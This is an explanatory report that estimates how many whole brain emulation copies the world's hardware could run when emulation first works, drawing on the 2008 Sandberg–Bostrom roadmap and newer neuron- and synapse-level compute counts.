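# How many brain emulations hardware could run when emulation first becomes feasible

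## What an emulation needs and how copies are counted

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one for a human or any other mammal. The usual plan is to preserve a brain after death, slice it, image the slices finely enough to show the contacts between cells, and turn the images into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, laid out this plan, and researchers in the field still use its vocabulary.

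Anyone who has the file for a working emulation can run it on more than one set of machines. Each running instance is a *copy*, which develops separately from the others once it starts. The first success could therefore mean one emulated person or a million, depending on how much computing a copy needs and how much the world has by then.

### Emulation and imitation

The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator of an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory did with their stored bits, without reproducing the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains and distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also matches the chain of causes inside the system, down to some chosen level of detail.

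They also define the distinction mathematically. Let x(t) be a brain's state at time t and I its inputs. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g gives the brain's behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rules F and G *simulates* the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It *emulates* the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

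Probably no model of a brain could match the original's behavior exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions and do well on anything similar to the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either recall the memory or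 report that there isn't one.

The difference between an imitation and an emulation affects how many copies can run. An imitation can run on little hardware because it doesn't have to model the brain's parts. An emulation has to model every part that affects what the brain does, so the hardware it needs depends on how many of those parts there are.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that gathers electrical signals from other cells and, when their sum passes a threshold, fires a brief pulse called a spike. The spike runs down a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, which determines how strongly an arriving spike pushes the next neuron towards or away from firing. Synapses also change with use. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and think that learning and memory depend on it.

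The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify that number and that the true count could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. The dispute hardly matters here, since the two ends differ by a factor of 1.6. The number of synapses is much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15), a tenfold range. The bottom of that range looks too low, because the best count they cite is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex alone.

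Synapses account for most of the computation because there are, on average, between 1,200 and 12,000 of them per neuron. The simplest spiking model of a neuron takes about 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of brain time. If a program also spends just one operation per millisecond on each synapse, the synapses require at least 30 times as much computation as the neurons, and possibly 3,000 times. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect the load to grow with the number of synapses (or of compartments, if the model divides each neuron into many small pieces).

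A program can avoid much of the arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Human neurons at rest fire on average only 0.5 to 4 times a second in the recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, so most synapses need no update at any given moment. But this doesn't reduce the memory needed, because idle synapses must still be stored.

A simulation can have as many neurons and synapses as a human brain without emulating any particular person's brain. In a recent record run, described in *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their wiring data came from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot resolve individual synapses. The imaging gave the probability that neurons in one small block of tissue connect to neurons in another, and the program drew individual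 synapses at random to match. It also drew the synapses' strengths at random. These stayed fixed during the run because the team left out plasticity, having too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

The random wiring also made the run easier than an emulation would be. If a synapse is a fixed random draw, the program doesn't have to store it, because it can regenerate it from the same seed whenever a spike arrives. In a test on 144 nodes, a more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the baseline, and regenerating the synapses instead of storing them cut it to 21.8%. A real person's synapses can't be regenerated from a seed, so an emulation has to store them. A run like this one is therefore good evidence of what supercomputers can do with human-sized networks, but it understates the memory that an emulation needs.

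### A scan, a model and a computer

Sandberg and Bostrom list three capabilities that an emulation needs, which they call scanning, translation and simulation. In plainer words:

- a **scan** that records the brain's neurons and the synapses joining them (a map of these is a *connectome*), along with whatever else turns out to matter, such as cell types and the sizes of synapses;
- a **model** that makes the scan run, meaning the rules by which neurons and synapses respond and change, and a way to read each part's settings off the images;
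- enough **computing** to run the result at a useful speed.

For the second item, Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation needs a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next, but not an understanding of how the brain thinks. If, say, rhythmic firing across the cortex binds a concept together, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if its makers don't know what the rhythm is for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding of function is necessary, if only to know which data to collect and how to tell whether the emulation works. It is still unknown how fine the parts must be. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions within molecules.

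Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently, into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and emulation with a body attached. The recordings mostly serve what this list calls the model. Researchers use them to set the parameters that a map of the wiring leaves open, and afterwards to check the model's behaviour. Under either division, a perfect scan is useless without a functional model to run it, as the LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out. The post treats scanning and modelling as largely independent problems, and computing advances for commercial reasons unrelated to brains, so scanning, modelling and computing could be ready in almost any order.

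They also differ in how often they recur. Scanning a brain is a huge job, since the raw images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, but each person needs only one scan. The modelling research can be reused across people, because a rule for how a type of cell responds should apply in every brain that contains that type. Fitting the model to a particular brain is extra work for each new person, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable basis for estimating its cost. After that, another copy of the same person needs no new scan or fitting, only hardware for as long as it runs. A large early population of emulations would therefore probably consist of many copies of very few people.

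Each copy also needs a simulated body and surroundings, or a robot. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a full body simulation takes around 100 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and convincing surroundings several hundred trillion. They call this a minuscule fraction of what the brain itself takes, which is right if a brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s. If a brain needs only 10^15, the body and surroundings would increase the computing required by about half, unless they were simplified.

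### The counting formula

With the one-time costs out of the way, the number of copies is a matter of division:

N = fH / (Cs)

H is all the computing hardware in existence, and f is the share of it that its owners give to emulations. C is the hardware one copy needs to run in *real time*, living through one second per second of clock time. The speed at which the copies actually run is s, where s = 1 is real time and s = 10 is ten times faster. H and C can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses an amount of hardware as a number of Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

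Multiplying both sides by s gives Ns = fH/C. The hardware fixes the total amount of emulated life per second, which the owners may divide among many slow copies or a few fast ones, so it makes sense to count in real-time copies and treat speed as a separate choice.

The LessWrong post estimates that each emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times real time. If reaching the fivefold speed takes all of that hardware, then C is 2,000 to 8,000 H100-equivalents. Other estimates of C differ from this one by many orders of magnitude, and C is by far the most uncertain term in the formula.

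It is also easy to divide by the wrong number. Writers on computing often express a quantity of hardware in "brain-equivalents". *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), for example, sets one brain at 10^16 FLOP/s, but warns that this is a reference unit, not a claim that this much computing would reproduce a human mind. Dividing the world's hardware by 10^16 FLOP/s roughly compares it with brains, but gives the number of copies only if a working emulation runs on that much.

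Besides processing power, each copy needs enough memory to hold its synapses, and the chips that share one brain need to pass spikes to each other fast enough to keep up. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory capacity and the links between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain, ahead of raw processing power. Processing power, memory and communication each set a ceiling on N, and the lowest of the three is the actual limit. The memory ceiling is fM/m, where M is the total memory of the existing hardware and m is the memory one copy occupies. This ceiling doesn't depend on the speed s, because a copy running at a tenth of normal speed takes up as much memory as a fast one.

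An example with invented round numbers shows how the ceilings interact. Suppose the world has a million H100s, a tenth of them run emulations, and the links between chips are good enough not to limit the number of copies. Those 100,000 chips have 8,000 terabytes of memory in total. One real-time copy needs the arithmetic capacity of 1,000 chips and 160 terabytes of memory.

| Speed of each copy | Copies the arithmetic allows | Copies the memory allows | Copies that run |
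| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 × real time | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 × real time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| real time | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1/10 of real time | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

The hardware has enough arithmetic to run 100 copies at real time but only enough memory for 50. The spare arithmetic lets those 50 run at double speed. Slowing them down doesn't make room for more, because the memory is already full. An estimate based only on FLOP/s would give 1,000 copies at a tenth of real time, which is 20 times too many.

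### A few copies or a hardware overhang

All of this gives N for any date on which emulation works. This report concerns the first such date, for which two quite different outcomes are possible.

In one scenario, the first emulation needs about as much hardware as anyone can afford. Only one copy or a handful can run at first, and the number grows as computing gets cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early copies to run slower than a living brain if computing is the scarce resource.

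The other outcome is a *hardware overhang*. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software, so a great many such systems probably exist soon after the first. For emulations, the overhang is the computing that already exists when the first emulation works, beyond what one copy needs. Anders Sandberg drew a similar contrast for AI in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk with Carl Shulman. He argued that an early singularity is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

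The likely outcome depends largely on whether computing, the scan or the model is ready last. It also depends on f, because most of the world's chips are already used for other work, and an overhang turns into copies only as fast as the owners of those chips make them available.

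## The 2008 roadmap's cost per brain at each level of detail

The hardware that one copy needs, C in the counting formula, depends mostly on how finely the model has to divide the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it separately for eight of their eleven levels, using one multiplication:

operations per second = parts × operations per update × updates per second

A "part" can be a synapse, a short stretch of nerve fibre, or the concentration of one chemical inside that stretch. Finer models have more parts, and they need more frequent updates because small things in a cell change faster than large ones.

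### Where a model can stop

These estimates are only useful if a modeller can leave out everything below some level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption *scale separation*. It holds when a system's large-scale behaviour depends on the small-scale detail only through a few summary quantities. An emulator of an old computer can ignore the electronics because digital chips have this property. Turbulent water lacks it, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small-scale flow as well.

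Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles more. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a few variables could stand in for the chemistry that sets its strength, or between single molecules and concentrations. They think a cut-off as high as the minicolumn, a small column of neurons in the cortex, is less likely. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. Tiny disturbances can therefore sometimes grow into differences in behaviour, which is a problem for a model that averages over groups of neurons but not for one that includes every neuron.

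If there is no cut-off at a level that a computer can handle, the number of copies is zero however much hardware exists. *Sims and Vulnerability*, an article on the ethics of emulated minds, quotes Sandberg as listing scale separation, the existence of such a cut-off, among the facts that "cannot be predicted beforehand". The roadmap's proposed test is to simulate the same small circuit at several levels and compare each version's behaviour with the real circuit's.

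### The levels and their costs

The roadmap gives no processing estimate for levels 1 and 2, which represent the brain as functional modules or connected regions. The table shows its figures for levels 3 to 9. Each level includes everything in the lower-numbered levels and adds more detail.

| Level | What the model tracks | Parts × operations × updates per second | FLOP/s in the roadmap | Memory (terabytes) |
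| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 × 1 × 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4, spiking network | every neuron's spikes and every synapse's state | 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5, electrophysiology | voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron's branches | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6, metabolome | concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each piece of each neuron | 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
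| 7, proteome | concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are | 10^19 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | the states of proteins that have joined into complexes | 10^20 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | where in the cell those complexes sit | 10^21 × 10^3 × 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |

Level 10 simulates single molecules and would require 10^43 FLOP/s, which is not feasible. The roadmap gives no figure for level 11, which simulates quantum interactions.

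The update rates depend on how fast the modelled biological processes happen. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of the two neurons they connect fired first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds, so a spiking model needs steps of around a millisecond. Ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane whose currents produce the spike, open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so a model that includes them needs about 10,000 steps per second.

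At level 5 the parts are *compartments*. Voltage can vary along a neuron's branches, so the modeller divides them into pieces short enough for the voltage to be nearly uniform within each one. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about as many compartments as synapses, or 10^15 in total (10,000 for each of 10^11 neurons).

### Levels 4 and 5 by hand

The roadmap's table gives 10^18 FLOP/s for level 4, but the factors it lists (10^15 connections, 10 operations and 10^3 updates per second) multiply to 10^19. The roadmap's forecast years also use the lower figure, since the gap between its dates for levels 3 and 4 matches a thousandfold increase in computation, not a ten-thousandfold one. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015), a widely used collection of estimates, repeats 10^18 without comment.

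The roadmap's table lists 10^18 FLOP/s and 8,000 terabytes of memory for level 4, but these figures don't match. The memory figure assumes 10^15 synapses at 8 bytes each, which would need 10^19 FLOP/s. The 10^18 may be a slip, or it may come from a count of 10^14 synapses. The true count is probably between 10^14 and 10^15. The neocortex alone has 164 trillion synapses, which would need 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s and about 1,300 terabytes. Level 4 is therefore best read as 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. A given amount of hardware could run a tenth as many copies at the upper figure as at the lower one.

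The level 5 row gives 10^22 FLOP/s only if each compartment takes 1,000 operations at each of 10,000 steps per second. The roadmap's table labels the 1,000 as operations per *millisecond*, which would make the requirement 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^3 = 10^21 FLOP/s.

The lower figure fits the roadmap's own evidence better. It reproduces a list of neuron models by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, in which the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of ion channels, take 1,200 operations per millisecond of brain time. That already covers every step within the millisecond. An appendix to the roadmap then makes the same calculation with 10^15 compartments and gets 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, apparently by treating the 1,200 operations as a cost per second. Corrected, it is 1.2 × 10^21. (The appendix's memory figure, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, is wrong too, because it counts the neurons twice. The same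 assumptions give 14,000 terabytes, close to the main table's 10,000.)

There is also a discrepancy in the other direction. At level 5 the roadmap counts 1,000 operations for each compartment, but from level 6 onwards it counts 1,000 for each variable in a compartment. A level 5 compartment has ten variables, so the later rule would give 10^23 instead of the printed 10^22. The printed figure is therefore in the middle of a range from 10^21 to 10^23, and part of the increase from level 5 to level 6 comes from the change in counting.

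The corrections most affect the gap between levels 4 and 5. In the printed figures, adding ion channels and compartments multiplies the required computation by 10,000. Multiplying the numbers out by hand gives 10^19 for level 4 and 10^21 for level 5, which differ by a factor of only 100.

More efficient neuron models might close even that gap. Izhikevich's own simplified model reproduces 21 of the firing features on his list using 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces 19 using 1,200. Running Izhikevich's model in every compartment would take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. But it doesn't represent the channels that produce spikes, so a modeller would have to add by hand the effect of anything that acts on a channel. Sandberg and Bostrom regard such models as possible shortcuts, depending on whether a neuron's inner workings affect the exact timing of its spikes.

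Moving from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the arithmetic by at least 100 but adds only a quarter to the memory. A level 4 synapse takes 4 bytes to identify the neuron it leads to and 4 for its state. (Four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, so a real program would need a fifth byte or more efficient addressing.) A level 5 compartment takes 10 bytes, one for each variable. Memory is therefore more likely to limit the number of copies if level 4 is detailed enough, and arithmetic is more likely to if it isn't.

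### Which level an emulation needs

The roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, where attendees took part in an informal poll on the level of detail an emulation would require. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two attendees were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, though most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. John Fiala, whose list of levels the roadmap adapted, thought capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and capturing the full contribution of ion channels and chemical signalling would probably take level 6 or finer. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, interpreted the consensus as detailed electrophysiology, give or take a level.

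The poll shows what a group of people who had thought hard about emulation found plausible in 2007. It was a sensible way to decide which levels to study, but it is poor evidence of how much detail an emulation needs. The roadmap's acknowledgements name only thirteen participants, and the roadmap includes neither the wording of the question nor a tally of the answers. The participants had all come to a workshop about how to achieve emulation, which was unlikely to attract people who doubt that any workable level exists. None of them had seen an emulation succeed at one level and fail at another. Even if they were right, the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed per brain differ by a factor of ten million between levels 4 and 6.

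A larger and more formal survey did not settle the question either. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how brains store long-term memories. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that the storage consists mainly of connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details, which seems to support level 4. However, a majority also said that extracting a memory from a static snapshot of a brain would require reading the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Response rates were low, at 7% for the general sample and 12% for memory specialists.

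Those two answers are compatible, because a scan may need to record finer detail than the model has to simulate. Some synapses, for example, are silent because their membranes lack a certain receptor. They look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope, so a scan has to detect the receptor molecules to tell them apart. A level 4 model can then store the result as a strength of zero, without simulating the molecules. The survey is therefore better evidence about what a scan must capture than about how much computing a copy needs.

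Zanichelli and colleagues also consider the question unsettled, but their minimum standard for calling a model an emulation includes neurons divided into compartments and interacting neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond to other signals). This standard corresponds to at least level 5 in the roadmap.

### The forecast years

Sandberg and Bostrom converted their computing requirements into dates by extrapolating the price of computing. They estimated that the number of operations a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. They then found the earliest year when $1 million of hardware could run a human brain in real time.

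Only the roadmap's commodity dates follow from its price formula. The supercomputer date for level 3 is 2008, and a footnote cites Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that had just passed 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $100 million. All the later supercomputer dates extrapolate from that point, so they also describe a $100 million machine. The last two columns of this table recompute the dates from the formula in the roadmap's appendix, keeping the printed FLOP/s figures.

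| Level | Commodity trend, $1 million | Supercomputer trend, printed as $1 million | Supercomputer trend, recomputed for $1 million | Supercomputer trend, recomputed for $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 | already possible in 2008 |
| 4 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 | 2015 |
| 5 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 | 2030 |
| 6 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 | 2041 |
| 9 | 2119 | 2063 | 2071 | 2060 |

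If level 4 requires 10^19 FLOP/s, the hardware would cost one million dollars in about 2030 on the supercomputer trend and 2049 on the commodity trend. All of these dates are extrapolated from trends up to 2008 and don't account for later hardware prices.

For a "Manhattan project" with a billion dollars to spend, the roadmap subtracts from its dates the time prices take to fall a thousandfold, which is 19.1 years on the commodity trend and 11.1 on the supercomputer trend. On the commodity trend, level 4 moves from 2042 to 2023 and level 5 from 2068 to 2049. On the supercomputer trend, the subtraction gives plausible results only with the recomputed dates. Subtracting 11.1 years from the printed date of 2019 would make a billion-dollar emulation at level 4 possible in 2008, when 10^18 FLOP/s at Roadrunner's price would have cost nearly $100 billion.

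The roadmap forecast that memory would become affordable before processing power. A million dollars would buy enough memory for level 4 or 5 in 2019 and for level 6 in 2029. Sandberg left memory out of his 2014 model because he expected it to be affordable many years before the processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues report memory shortages in today's largest simulations, which suggests that he should have included it.

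The roadmap scales the costs down to animals by their number of synapses. The table shows how many years sooner an emulation of each animal becomes affordable than a human one, for the same budget and level of detail.

| Animal | Synapses, as a share of the human number | Years earlier, commodity trend | Years earlier, supercomputer trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macaque | 14% | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Cat | 3% | 9.7 | 5.6 |
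| Rat | 0.26% | 16 | 9.6 |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 19 | 11 |

Emulating a mouse brain takes a thousandth of the computing that a human brain does, so it becomes feasible earlier by the same number of years as if the budget for a human emulation rose from a million dollars to a billion. When a mouse emulation costs a million dollars to run, a human one at the same level of detail costs a billion, which a government could afford if it had the scan and the model. The gap of 11 or 19 years between mouse and human emulation applies only if the budget stays the same.

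### How the level changes the number of copies

Suppose, as a round number, that emulations have 10^22 FLOP/s of computing between them. Counting arithmetic alone, and using the ranges worked out above for levels 4 and 5, that is enough for:

| Level | FLOP/s per copy | Copies in real time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10^15 | 10 million |
| 4 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 5 | 10^21 to 10^23 | 0.1 to 10 |
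| 6 | 10^25 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 10^30 | 0.00000001 |

A fraction means a single copy would run slower than a living brain. One second of experience would take about 17 minutes at level 6 and three years at level 9.

The cost per brain varies more than any other term in the formula. Going from level 4 to level 6, which the workshop's consensus treated as equally open, divides the number of copies by at least a million. Raising the share of hardware that goes to emulations from 1% to 100% multiplies the number of copies by 100, and waiting ten years multiplies it by about 40 on the roadmap's commodity trend and 500 on its supercomputer trend. Uncertainty in the number of synapses accounts for a factor of ten. Including glia, the non-neuronal brain cells that may also process information, would increase the storage at least tenfold but the arithmetic by much less, because glia work on a timescale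 of seconds.

Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from the level of detail they assume. AI Impacts found estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s for the computing needed to replicate a human brain's relevant activity. The lowest estimate in the roadmap's own list, at level 3, scales up from the retina's image processing. The highest, at level 10, treats the protein filaments inside cells as computing elements.

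An emulation can use different levels for different parts of the brain, but a small part at a more detailed level can take most of the compute. If 1% of the brain needed level 6 and the rest only level 5, the total at the roadmap's printed figures would be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP/s, with about 10^23 of that for the 1%. This total is eleven times what the whole brain would need at level 5.

The level of detail also depends partly on what the modellers know. A coarser model needs less computing but more understanding, because someone has to work out what the omitted parts were doing and find a simple rule to replace them. A team that can't yet tell which details are safe to omit may have to simulate them all, so the first emulation could run at a finer level than later ones and need far more computing per copy.

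## Newer counts of the operations one brain needs

The 2008 roadmap's estimates run from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s because they cover almost every level of detail a model might need. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for the same reason. They made estimates for only two specific models, counting the arithmetic each one takes per neuron and per synapse and multiplying by the number of neurons and synapses in a brain.

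### The two reference models

The simpler model has *leaky integrate-and-fire* neurons. The program stores one number for each neuron, its voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and between signals it drifts back to a resting value. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the program resets it. The synapses follow an *alpha function*: each arriving spike causes a current that rises and then fades, with the same shape and strength every time. These neurons have no ion channels or branches, and they can't reproduce some common firing patterns, such as bursts.

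The more detailed model gives each neuron five compartments, enough to separate the cell body from a few sections of the branches that receive its input. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, so spikes arise from sodium and potassium currents instead of from a threshold that the modeller sets. The synapses are of the *Tsodyks–Markram* type, in which each spike uses up part of a synapse's limited resources. These recover within seconds, so a synapse's effect depends on how recently it was active.

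Neither model includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form new memories. Both also leave out glia and neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues' own minimum standard for an emulation requires neuromodulators, so neither model meets it. They present the first model as a lower bound and the second as an illustration of moderate complexity, and they warn that a highly detailed neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

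### The detailed model's total

An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* works through the arithmetic for the detailed model. The LessWrong user djbinder published the post in 2026. Its appendices are credited to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and described there as rough estimates, so they need checking, but most of the steps are short enough to check by hand. The figures for computation per neuron and per synapse come from the data files behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report.

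| Part | Number | FLOP/s for each | FLOP/s in total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 × 10^6 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 2% |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 8 × 10^4 | 1.36 × 10^19 | 98% |
| Whole brain | | | 1.39 × 10^19 | |

The program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second of brain time. A synapse therefore takes 8 operations per step, and a neuron takes 345, or 69 per compartment. The neuron figure looks reasonable, because it comes to 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, and Izhikevich's older list gives 1,200 for a single Hodgkin–Huxley neuron.

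The synapse figure is less certain, and nearly the whole total depends on it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers have published far less about how much computation synapse models need than about how much neuron models need. The count of 170 trillion synapses is also probably too low, since it is barely more than the count for the neocortex alone. With 10^15 synapses, the top of the usual range, the total would be 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

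This model includes ion channels, which would put it at level 5 in the roadmap, but it needs about as much computation as the roadmap's level 4 because it has only five compartments per neuron, where the roadmap assumes 10,000. At 69 operations per step, each extra compartment per neuron adds 5.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s across the brain, so 10,000 of them would take 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is close to the 10^21 that the roadmap's assumptions give for level 5 at the lower end, so the computation per compartment is fairly similar in the two counts. With 200 compartments per neuron, this model's neurons would need nearly as much computation as its synapses, and the total would almost double.

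Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a human brain would need a very large cluster, but one within the reach of systems like Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI. They put Colossus's theoretical peak at over 10^20 FLOP/s, which would seem to be enough for seven copies in real time. But that peak comes from the H100's tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying dense matrices. djbinder argues that a brain simulation can't use them because its connections are sparse and irregular. The chip's ordinary cores can do 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers. On those cores, 100,000 H100s supply at most 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, slightly less than one copy needs in real time.

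### The simpler model's total

A similar calculation gives a rough total for the simpler model. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, or 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 86 billion of them. An alpha-function synapse has two changing variables and a Tsodyks–Markram synapse has three, so the alpha-function synapse should take about 5 operations per step instead of 8. For 170 trillion alpha-function synapses, that is about 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 10,000 steps per second, or 9 × 10^17 at 1,000 steps per second, which is often enough for neuron models without ion channels.

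If the program updates every synapse at every time step, leaving out the ion channels, the compartments and the short-term changes in synapses saves surprisingly little computation. With equal time steps, the simpler model needs about two thirds as many operations as the detailed one. Most of the operations in both models update synapses where nothing is happening.

### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

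A *clock-driven* simulation updates everything at every step, while an *event-driven* one updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. For a Tsodyks–Markram synapse, event-driven updating can be just as accurate. Three numbers describe the synapse: how much of its neurotransmitter is left, what fraction of that the next spike will release, and how much current is still flowing. Between spikes, each number returns to its resting value along an exponential curve, so when the next spike comes, the program can calculate all three directly without going through the thousands of steps in between.

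An appendix to the LessWrong post counts the operations for one such update. The three exponentials take about 25 each, the effect of the spike takes 6, passing the current to the receiving neuron takes 2, and bookkeeping takes about 10. The sum is 93, which the appendix rounds up to 100. If neurons fire once a second on average, a synapse costs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, a saving of 800 times. (The 2 operations for passing on the current assume that the neuron keeps a running total for each compartment, which works if the synapses there have currents that fade at the same rate.)

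The reduction for the whole brain is much smaller, because the neurons still need an update at every step. The voltages in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron change continuously, and its branches can produce electrical events between incoming spikes. The computation for synapses falls from 1.36 × 10^19 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, while the figure for neurons stays at 3.0 × 10^17. The total is 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 44 times less than before, and neurons account for 95% of it.

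Even if synapses cost nothing, the saving could not exceed 47 times. In general the limit is

maximum saving = 1 + r/43

where r is the number of synapses per neuron, about 2,000 here, and 43 is the clock-driven cost of a neuron divided by that of a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven synapses to save several orders of magnitude even in the detailed model. On these costs a saving of 1,000 times would take 43,000 synapses per neuron, several times more than any estimate for the human brain. The range of 10 to 50 times in the LessWrong post is much closer, though its top is slightly too high for a model without long-term plasticity.

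Real programs also lose time to memory access and communication, which a count of operations leaves out. When a neuron fires, the program has to access about 2,000 synapses scattered across memory, and graphics chips are bad at scattered access. In one published benchmark, a graphics chip's advantage was about a third as large with event-driven synapses as with clock-driven ones. Spikes must also travel between thousands of chips. The appendix includes a guess that this slows the program by another factor of 2 to 5, but nobody has published a benchmark at that scale.

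The table shows how these overheads affect the saving at firing rates across the range recorded in resting humans. It counts lost time as extra arithmetic on the synapses, because neither problem affects the neuron updates.

| Average spikes per second | No overhead | Synapses 3 times slower | Synapses 15 times slower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 46 times | 43 times | 33 times |
| 1 | 44 times | 40 times | 25 times |
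| 4 | 38 times | 28 times | 11 times |

In the worst of these cases, the program needs hardware that can perform 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Some cells fire too often for event-driven updating to help much. Without overheads, an event-driven synapse needs less hardware than a clock-driven one up to 800 spikes per second. If event-driven updating runs 15 times slower, that limit drops to about 53. Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellum, fire 20 to 100 times a second in animal studies, so clock-driven updating might be better for their outgoing synapses. There are so few of these cells that this would hardly change the total.

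Event-driven updating also makes the total less sensitive to the number of synapses. Going from 170 trillion synapses to 10^15 raises the clock-driven total almost sixfold, but the event-driven total only from 3.1 × 10^17 to 4.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The number of compartments becomes more important. With 100 compartments per neuron, the event-driven total would be about 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly 20 times higher than with five.

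Event-driven synapses reduce the simpler model's total far more, because its neurons need much less computation. An alpha-function synapse shouldn't need more operations per spike than a Tsodyks–Markram one, so at one spike per second the simpler model's synapses need at most 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and its synapses and neurons together need at most 2 × 10^16. With event-driven synapses, the more detailed model therefore needs at least fifteen times as much computation as the simpler one, although the difference was small without them. Whether an emulation needs ion channels and compartments thus has a larger effect on the number of copies once the program is efficient.

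### The cost of learning

Most uses of an emulation require long-term plasticity. djbinder expects an emulation with frozen synapses to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer. How much arithmetic plasticity adds depends mostly on which learning rule turns out to be right.

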